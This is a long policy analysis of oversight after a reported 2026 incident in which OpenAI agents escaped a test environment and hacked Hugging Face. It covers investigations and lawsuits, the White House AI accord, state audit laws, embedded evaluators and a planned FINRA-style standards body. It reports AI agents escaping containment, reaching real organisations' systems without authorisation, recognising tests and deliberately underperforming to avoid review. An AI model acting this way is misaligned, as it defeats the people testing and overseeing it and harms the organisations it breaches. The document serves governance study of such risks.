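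On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company, alleging that inadequate testing and security allowed the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time he sued. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. If the numbers are right, OpenAI told investigators about dozens of incidents that it had not made public.

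Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, they would owe $400,000 in total, about the value of the free model access that METR and Redwood used in six days. A court could count violations differently. The injunction he requests would probably matter more than the penalties, because it could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

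### Who stopped and restarted the work

OpenAI made the decisions to halt the test and the models. It blocked the test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. OpenAI seems to have lacked an accurate list of where every version was running, and an outside body with the power to halt a model would need one.

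OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and suspended work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. It also decided what could restart. OpenAI's technical report describes a case-by-case process with restrictions on networks, prompts and monitoring, but no approval by an outside body. METR and Redwood had no formal say because their agreement excluded OpenAI's planned fixes.

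OpenAI could have asked an outside team to attack the rebuilt test environment and waited to restart until that team failed to break out. Such a test would have been especially useful before 20 September, when, according to California's complaint, an agent escaped during a training run after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened.

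It is harder to tell whether OpenAI adopted anyone's recommendations. According to The Decoder, METR called in July for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. METR had by then documented 44 cases of AI agents misbehaving. OpenAI accepted an outside investigation and shared more than 1,000 records of the main model's work. However, the investigators could not run that model, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too. The agreement also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

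OpenAI gave the investigators more data after they complained that some was missing. It says their work informed its own analysis, and in its action plan it promises stronger isolation, more monitoring and a centralised process for handling incidents. But those measures may have been suggested by OpenAI's own staff or by CrowdStrike. To show which advice it followed, OpenAI could publish each recommendation, its response and the date of any change.

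### Pressure on the evaluators

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC also intends to examine METR. In mid-October the agency was still planning to send demands to outside organisations later, so METR's willingness to do this work had not yet been tested by such a demand.

Such a demand could improve oversight, because METR and Redwood's private report contains evidence that the public version leaves out, and the FTC could check whether the redactions concealed anything important. But a small nonprofit would have to spend time and probably money on lawyers, after investigating for free. Developers might also share less with METR if they expected a regulator to get their secrets. In the volunteer's dilemma, this would raise the burden on whichever body acts and make it more tempting to leave the next investigation to somebody else.

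The FTC would cause less damage by requesting only the private report, with protection for trade secrets, than by searching broadly through METR's correspondence. It could also ask OpenAI first, since OpenAI has the original records.

Evaluators face pressure from developers too. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express), although both companies had publicly supported editorial independence the previous month. OpenAI replied that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms.

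That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. That fear could weaken the next investigation, because METR and Redwood relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers to understand the records.

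### Proposals for an international body

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports three main requests:

- developers should adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory tests before release and assessments by outside experts with enough access;
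- governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members should consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance, and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the proposed body would start without the two leading AI powers. Mandatory testing by itself would have done little to prevent the attack, which happened during a test. Unless developers contain agents better, more tests could give them more chances to escape.

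About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, addressed that problem in an open letter on 13 October. They called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

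Disconnecting the models from the internet would have made the attack on Hugging Face far more difficult. It would also make some tests less realistic or more laborious, because agents often need to download software or browse the web. Developers could copy the necessary material into the test environment beforehand, and this extra work seems reasonable when testing a model's ability to hack.

The argument for a registry is stronger still. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already has an AI incident monitor, but its entry on this attack contains AI-generated text and does not represent the organisation's official view. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), as the entry is titled, states that no customer data was stolen. Hugging Face later reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. A registry would be more reliable if companies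 had to report incidents directly and correct their reports as they learned more.

The scientists argued in their letter that voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House accord signed two weeks earlier, were not enough. Days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. That depends partly on whether courts agree that the Act covers models that escape during tests.

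### Many inquiries and nobody in charge

The inquiries give some support to the view that several investigators find more than a single investigator would. Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attackers. METR and Redwood showed how many agents took part, and California's investigators reportedly learned of incidents that OpenAI had not published. OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

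The opposite worry is that many bodies were involved without any one of them being in charge. A former OECD official makes this complaint in IPS Journal about the UN Security Council's September meeting on AI, where many members noted that their work should not encroach on other UN agencies. The official argues that international banking supervision works because it brings together officials with roughly the same responsibilities, while most governments have no equivalent official for AI. The article is about AI governance in general, but the inquiries into this attack had a similar problem. METR studied the agents' behaviour, the FTC is studying possible harm to consumers, and Bonta is pursuing violations of California law. None of them was responsible for deciding whether OpenAI's test environment was safe enough to use again.

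Merging the inquiries would not have solved this, and might have left everyone dependent on OpenAI's account. It would be better to name one public investigator in advance and require both the developer and the victim to preserve their records for it. Other bodies could still investigate separately, but that investigator would have to decide whether the developer could restart and explain the decision publicly. It would also have to resolve discrepancies such as the one between OpenAI's 27 public reports and the more than 80 incidents in California's complaint.

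## The White House accord and the state audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on how the companies should check their own AI models. It asks each company to hire an outside auditor, which some state legislators also want, but it relies on the companies to keep their word. The accord did not create a joint board, no civil society group signed it, and the government took on no duty to supervise.

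### Four layers of checks

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord, which describes four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
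3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

These layers might have helped at OpenAI over the summer. An internal checking team could have asked why staff saw no need to stop the test after the alert of 27 June, and an auditor could have examined how often such alerts led to action. The fourth layer could also have helped OpenAI's directors, who learned of Microsoft's test in India only by chance, because a committee that hears directly from an auditor depends less on what the chief executive chooses to mention.

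The third layer's wording has a weakness, though, because each company decides what it intends its controls to do. If a company intends to review alerts once a week and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a few days.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The Frontier Model Forum already does similar work, but with different members. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the accord's six signatories, while Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not Forum members as of June.

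### What the accord leaves out

The accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review points out. It also doesn't specify what makes an auditor independent, which tests the auditor should run, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The original 308-word page had no deadlines and named no auditors, according to the newsletter AI Central.

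These gaps matter most for the auditor, which each company can choose and pay, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. National Law Review argues that a company-selected auditor can still do a meaningful review, but that its credibility will depend on safeguards the accord doesn't contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an industry body to certify auditors, which might provide some of those safeguards.

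The board committee must ensure that managers fix problems, but the accord doesn't specify what the committee should do if an auditor finds a serious one the week before a release. The committee could accept a promise to fix the problem later, or it could delay the release if the full board had given it that power.

The accord is also a step back from what the administration wanted earlier in the year. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm thinks the September accord went in the other direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing".

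### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.) The announcement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), gave it four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it;
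- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
- Emil Michael, a senior defence official;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

All four are government officials, so the Force isn't a joint board either. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who signed the accord, also advises Trump on AI. Trump said the Force would coordinate the government's contact with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. This would let them be heard without giving them a say in the outcome.

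The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends around 12 February 2027. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents.

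The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The warning sounds tougher than the accord, but the leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting. Clayton has argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can address AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that the charter calls for preventing overregulation.

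If Michael's system works, it could be more useful than the accord. OpenAI found the first signs of trouble with its agents in May and did not recognise the attack on Hugging Face until July. An official who had received similar warnings from several developers might have seen a pattern that each company missed. But a developer can only report what it has noticed, and the Force has not announced any penalty for failing to report.

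### The first deadlines

On 3 December, members of the Force met the signatories and set some dates, which the White House published. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
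| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

These deadlines are real progress on a document that had none. But although the companies agreed to hire auditors, the list sets no date for finishing an audit. The order is also a little strange, because a company that hires its auditor on the last day of December may not have minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. If the board committee meets on schedule, the auditor may have been at work for only a month, so the committee will probably rely mostly on what managers tell it.

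CNA lists only officials and the companies as participants. Public interest groups may have talked to the Force separately, but they don't appear to have been present when it agreed on the dates.

### Whether the FTC could punish a broken promise

The companies made their commitments in public, so the FTC might be able to treat a broken one as deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks this could make a voluntary document partly enforceable. The FTC would need no new law to do this, as it has long pursued companies that break their own privacy policies.

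Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency would have to show that the company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what those customers buy or do. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Much of the accord is too vague for this. A court can't easily say whether a company's controls are "robust", and AI Central complains that the accord uses "should" throughout. The closing lines are firmer, because they state that each company is committed to the controls and audits. The December dates help more, because if a company has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, the FTC can show it missed the date without arguing about what "robust" means. A company that only said it would "aim" to hold a committee meeting could defend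 itself by showing it tried.

The FTC would also need to show that the company itself made the promise. The White House made the dates public in a statement, so a company could argue that the statement overstated what it had agreed to. The FTC's case would be much stronger if the company had repeated the promise on its own website or in a sales contract.

Materiality might be easier to prove than it looks. According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so the companies could hardly argue that nobody was supposed to rely on the layers. A bank that chose a model because an outsider had audited its controls would be a good witness, unlike someone who uses a free chatbot and has never heard of the accord.

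Even a successful case might do the company little harm. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually gets an order forbidding the conduct, and a company that breaks the order risks civil penalties. A company could also announce that it no longer follows the accord, and customers would then have little reason to be misled. A company that kept every promise could still release a dangerous model, because deception law punishes companies for acting differently from what they claim.

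Ferguson's position makes enforcement harder to predict. He runs the FTC, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and helps lead the Force, which wants the accord to succeed. According to AI Central, he has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. He may be eager to catch the companies breaking their commitments, or reluctant to embarrass a president who calls the accord "morally binding".

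The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that the government has too much discretion. Nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are good enough, or whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action. An administration that disliked a particular developer could use that uncertainty against it. The institute thinks the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic shows that such powers are easy to abuse.

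### What the states add

States can make measures mandatory that are voluntary under the accord. Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to the accord's third layer because it calls for independent audits every year from 2028, although a single audit might be enough to satisfy the accord's wording indefinitely.

California's SB 53 created the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models but, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, it gives the state no authority over their release. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state's attorney general to approve private organisations that would certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary and would help developers in court if someone sued over an injury or damaged property. AB 1405, from the same year, originally proposed that auditors register with the state and that people be able to report an auditor's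 misconduct.

New York's RAISE Act mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It is therefore more like SB 53 than an audit law, although a published plan gives an auditor something specific to check.

These measures regulate different people, so they overlap less than they appear to. A register of auditors would fill one of the accord's larger gaps, since there would at least be a record of who the auditors are and of any complaints against them. Certification gives developers a reason to invite scrutiny, but certifiers would need customers, which could lead to forum shopping.

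Congress could later replace some of this with a national law. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that federal law copy recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its own four steps into law. Developers should find the accord much easier to comply with than the state laws, so Congress's choice of starting point matters. A federal law built on the accord's wording could require an auditor without requiring an annual audit, a published safety plan or an incident report.

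### One developer with several auditors

A hypothetical developer in 2028 has signed the accord. Illinois requires it to undergo an annual audit, and New York requires it to report incidents. The developer has also sought a certificate from the kind of private organisation that SB 813 first proposed.

| Who checks | Why the check happens | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The accord's auditor | The developer's promise | A committee of the developer's own board |
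| The Illinois auditor | State law | The state, if the developer doesn't meet its legal duties |
| The certifier | The developer's request | The certifier, which can refuse a certificate; the attorney general, who can withdraw approval from the certifier |
| New York officials | A reported incident | The state |

The developer would reasonably want to avoid paying for the same work three times. The auditors and the certifier could all use the same server logs, test results and list of models in use, in an agreed format, as long as each could ask for more. This would not weaken the checks much if the records were complete.

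Sharing conclusions is riskier. If one firm does all three reviews, it will presumably miss the same faults each time. Three separate firms would probably catch more, although they'd still rely on the same records from the developer.

Suppose the developer reviews alerts about its agents once a week, as its internal rules require. The accord's auditor finds that the control is operating as intended. But the developer's published safety plan commits it to reviewing alerts within a day, so an auditor who checks the company against that plan finds a serious failure. Both findings are correct because the auditors applied different standards. The developer could then advertise the first result, and a customer who saw only that advertisement would not know about the second.

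The founders of these schemes could prevent some of this by agreeing that the stricter finding stands until somebody resolves the conflict. They would also need to decide who reports a dangerous model, because the accord doesn't require its auditor to tell a regulator about one. If the Illinois auditor assumes that the board committee already knows, and the committee assumes that the state does, the developer's four overseers could all fail to object.

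### Embedded evaluators

An annual audit would also have been too slow for the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in came less than seven weeks after the first sign of agents reaching the internet. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with an employee's access, could have read the agents' messages as staff found them.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators and for slower development across the industry. Anthropic committed unilaterally to hosting evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies signed the accord later that month, but its wording is weaker, since an "external auditor or evaluator" could satisfy it by visiting for a week.

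Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means, so Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to describe different levels of access. Shared terms matter because "employee-level access" could mean only a desk, a chat account and the company handbook, or it could include training records and the ability to run unreleased models.

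The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has tried to settle such questions before companies do. Its AEF-1 standard of December 2025 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and comes with a checklist. On 18 September 2026, the forum published an open letter, "Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators", calling on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators. More than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

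The two documents concern access and independence. An evaluator needs access to find dangers and independence to warn others about them without the company's permission. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI fell between two extremes: full access with publication subject to the company's approval, and freedom to publish after seeing only a demonstration.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded the Forum and chairs it. Like developers, evaluators have an interest in rules that favor them, such as rules that bring them more work and better access. Still, shared minimum conditions help a small evaluator negotiate. If it refuses a contract that gives the company control over its conclusions, the company can't as easily find a rival that will accept. This only works if most evaluators hold to the conditions, including those that badly need the money.

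Embedded evaluators also have no authority to stop a test. If one had objected on 27 June, OpenAI could have continued the test anyway. The company could fix this with little effort by agreeing that a written objection from the evaluator pauses a test for 48 hours and goes straight to the board committee. That would connect the September pledges to the accord's fourth layer and leave a record of who overruled the objection.

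### Whether self-policing can work

The best argument for the accord is that it can change as fast as the technology. The Cato Institute thinks that detailed rules set in advance tend to become too prescriptive, and that companies avoid the delays of government licensing when they choose their own auditors. An audit might find a flaw before anyone gets hurt. After an accident, its records could also help a court tell recklessness from a blind spot shared by the whole industry. These benefits seem plausible, but the court would need to get the records, and the auditor would need to have asked good questions.

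The accord also has the advantage of speed. The companies agreed on four layers of checks in September and on dates for them in December, whereas Illinois's annual audits don't begin until 2028. For at least a year, the accord's auditors may be the only ones some developers are committed to having.

The Cato Institute is also concerned that a new company that never signed the accord would owe nothing under it. It adds that courts might eventually treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, and smaller companies would then have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

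AI Central makes a harsher version of this complaint, arguing that the signatories already run all four layers, so the accord adds no costs for them, while open-model developers and smaller rivals would bear the full cost if Congress made it law. It also notes that the accord asks for less than these companies had publicly demanded earlier in September. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster", presumably more out of concern for safety than for competition.

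AI Central's claim about existing practice is probably too sweeping. In December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, which they would have had little reason to promise if all six already had them. Some may be renaming an existing team, and others may be starting from very little. The concern about smaller rivals is more serious, but Congress could address it by applying the duties only to developers of the most capable models.

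Rost's April 2026 preprint predates the accord but provides a useful test for it. He rates six systems of AI governance on six qualities and finds the developers' voluntary commitments "failing" on four, including accountability. The commitments he examined, such as the White House pledges of 2023 and the companies' own safety policies, met none of the conditions in Bovens's definition of accountability, which he uses. Some observers thought Anthropic weakened its safety policy when it revised it in May 2025, but no outside body could make the company explain why it made the changes.

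Rost acknowledges that these are one author's ratings, and another analyst might give higher ones. He also credits developers with investing more in safety than any law required. The accord would improve on the earlier pledges because an auditor would produce information and a board committee could question managers about it. But it would probably still fail Rost's standard, which requires an independent forum and a record of enforcement. A committee of the company's own directors isn't independent in that sense, and nobody has enforced anything yet.

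Rost also points out that recent models can often tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, a problem that neither the accord nor the state measures address. An auditor that runs a few tests and finds nothing wrong may have learned only how the model behaves during an audit. Auditors would do better to examine records of ordinary use as well, which the accord permits but doesn't require.

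The signatories could answer some of these criticisms without waiting for a law. Each could publish its auditor's name and fee, the questions it asked the auditor to answer, and the auditor's own summary, which the company could edit only to remove security details. If they did so before the Force finishes its work in February 2027, Congress would have some evidence about whether the audits found anything.

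## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its model, FINRA

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body that would write safety standards for frontier AI and certify outside auditors, such as those the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its own members. A federal agency supervises FINRA, but the three companies reportedly plan to start without federal supervision. Unless they give civil society some seats, only competing companies will share control of the Authority.

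### From a federal body to a private one

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who was running Google's AI efforts at the time. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called in July 2026 for a US standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. He did not mention seats for rights groups or unions.

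Under this proposal, any model that scored above a threshold on certain benchmarks would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. The rules would cover foreign and open models but exempt models below the threshold. If the danger became serious enough, the authority could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

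Using benchmarks to decide which models need a review is risky. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. A model that did this could score below the threshold for review and so avoid the review meant to detect deception.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei favoured a stronger body, a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from its first day. Hassabis was more optimistic about a quick agreement. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he was hearing "very positive" noises from the administration and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

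Within a week, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

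### What is known about the Authority

The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify auditors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that it would turn the three companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks. Such benchmarks would make vague promises easier to check, but standards based on what the companies have already promised may not require much more of them.

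The companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, and they had not announced its budget or the make-up of its board. Stan notes that its enforcement powers also remained undefined. The companies had reportedly approached two possible leaders: Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who sat on the Homeland Security AI board as White House science adviser.

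Most of these details come from anonymous sources, and the Authority's launch remains unconfirmed. One aggregator website claims that it formally launched in October 2026, but the companies had reportedly been aiming for the end of the year or early 2027. OpenAI's September statement, which is better evidence, described a body the companies were still working on. Hassabis may now have more time for the project. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

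The accord's signatories agreed to hire their first auditors by 31 December 2026, so a 2027 launch would be slightly too late for the Authority to certify those auditors before they are hired. The Authority might then have to decide whether to certify firms that its own founders had already chosen. Rejecting one would embarrass a founder, so the Authority should publish its criteria before it reviews any applicants.

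### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who sell securities, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, and FINRA had more than 3,000 member firms in 2024.

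Suppose FINRA suspects a brokerage firm of charging customers improper fees. FINRA's examiners can demand the firm's records and question its staff, and FINRA can bar people from the industry if they refuse to cooperate. A hearing panel that finds against the firm can fine, suspend or expel it. An expelled firm generally can't keep operating, because the law makes membership a condition of doing business.

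The firm can appeal within FINRA and then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC reviews the evidence for itself and can reduce or cancel the penalty. After that, the firm can go to a federal appeals court.

FINRA must also file proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. If FINRA neglects its duties, the SEC can sanction it or remove its officers. The SEC is therefore FINRA's forum in Bovens's sense, and the Authority's founders are copying FINRA without such a forum.

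FINRA's board includes people from the brokerage industry, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this majority doesn't fully protect the public's priorities, because of "composition drift". Public governors' conflicts of interest can change over time and pull the board away from those priorities, even if the number of public seats stays the same.

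### The Alpine Securities case

A court case involving Alpine Securities, a small brokerage firm, shows why the timing of public review matters. In 2022, a FINRA panel ruled that Alpine should be expelled for taking customers' money and charging unreasonable fees, and ordered it to stop the misconduct while it appealed. FINRA later accused Alpine of violating that order thousands of times and began a faster proceeding to expel it.

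Alpine sued, arguing in part that the US government cannot give its power to a private body without keeping the final say. FINRA replied that the SEC had the final say because Alpine could appeal to it. But an appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend an expulsion, so Alpine would probably have gone out of business before the SEC decided.

In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine in the fast proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to seek review had run out. The court found that Alpine would probably win its challenge to the lack of SEC review before expulsion. It left FINRA's other powers in place and did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

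If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to keep models off the US market, a developer could make a similar argument. Delaying a model by a month is less drastic than closing a company, but a developer might call the damage irreparable because the market moves so fast. Congress could prepare for this by letting the body impose a short hold and requiring a federal agency to confirm or lift it within, say, ten days.

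The Alpine ruling matters less for the Authority as currently planned, because Alpine objected to power that comes from the government, whereas a voluntary association can usually expel a member under its own contract. The Authority might therefore have more legal freedom than FINRA to expel a member, but the expelled company could keep selling its models.

### What optional membership costs

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The Authority, as reported in September |
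|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, then compulsory for frontier models sold in the US | Three founding companies; no legal duty to join |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
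| Money | Mostly fees from members | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Access to evidence | Can demand records and testimony | Developers share models before release | Not announced |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, which generally ends the business | Keeping a model off the US market | Not announced |
| Outside appeal | The SEC, then the courts | Not specified | Not announced |

The lack of compulsory membership limits everything else the Authority could do. Let M be what membership is worth to a developer, for example in sales to banks that want a certified model. Let L be the cost of obeying an order, such as a two-month delay. If the developer can leave freely, obeying makes financial sense only if

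M > L

If membership is worth $300 million and the delay would cost $1 billion, the developer is better off leaving. Threatening it with a large fine wouldn't help, because it could leave instead of paying. For a stockbroker, membership is worth nearly as much as the whole business, so quitting rarely makes sense.

The Authority could make leaving more expensive without a new law. Each member could pay a deposit, D, into a fund that someone else controls, and forfeit it if the member quits to avoid an order. Obeying would then make sense if M + D > L. In this example, a private contract would need a deposit of more than $700 million to replace the law. Governments and insurers could also raise M by insisting on certified models.

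The Authority would also have fewer members than FINRA. If its three founders contributed equally, the departure of one would remove a third of its budget, whereas losing a typical member would barely affect FINRA's. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose limiting each contributor to 20 per cent, which would require at least five funders.

Without a public supervisor, the Authority also couldn't count on getting the information it needs. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies still decide how much access outside evaluators get. Without guaranteed access, even a standards body with independent directors could examine only what developers chose to show it.

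Even a compulsory review before release would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Mehta proposes starting with the models that companies use internally, which often include the most capable versions and face the least regulation. The Authority's planned standards on incident reporting could cover some of this internal use, but would help only after something had gone wrong.

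### Why a coordinated slowdown is legally risky

Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown. Without government backing, that would be legally dangerous because US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are particularly suspicious of agreements to limit output, and an agreement among three rivals to hold back their best models could look like one.

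Good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price when bidding for work. The society argued that this competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and said the society should take it to Congress.

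Technical standards are less risky, since they can improve products and help customers compare them, but companies can abuse them too. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit brought new members to a fire safety association's annual meeting to vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to this conduct, even though it was a vote on a safety standard. Developers of closed models could similarly push for a rule that open models can't meet.

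Public supervision gives FINRA's industry some protection from antitrust law. In 1975, the Supreme Court decided that antitrust law did not apply to the commissions that the New York Stock Exchange fixed for its members, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. Courts don't extend this protection to everything a regulated company does. Still, when federal oversight was dropped, the three companies lost a possible legal defence as well as a supervisor.

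The risk might be lower if the Authority published its safety tests in advance and applied them to one model at a time. Each developer would then decide alone when to release a model that had passed. Mehta suggests a similar system, in which safety requirements tighten automatically when capabilities across the industry advance faster than usual. A public coordinator would follow a published index and explain its decisions, and the requirements could include limits on how quickly companies deploy new models. Developers would be responding to a public rule instead of making a private deal.

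The threat of an antitrust case is credible because Andrew Ferguson, who has already criticized the developers' safety campaign, runs one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

### Keeping the founders from running it

The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded evaluator with a credit-rating agency that takes money from the companies whose bonds it rates. This arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The council's article, written by two former government AI officials and a colleague, advises separating three jobs from the start, with separate money for each:

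- writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested", using no money from AI companies;
- building shared testing tools, which AI companies should pay for, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons;
- evaluating the models.

The three companies have started almost the opposite way, by making standards-writing the Authority's main task. Following the council's advice would mean finding neutral funding for the Authority, which could be difficult now that the plan for a federal body has stalled. Charitable funding isn't automatically neutral. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has a large stake in OpenAI.

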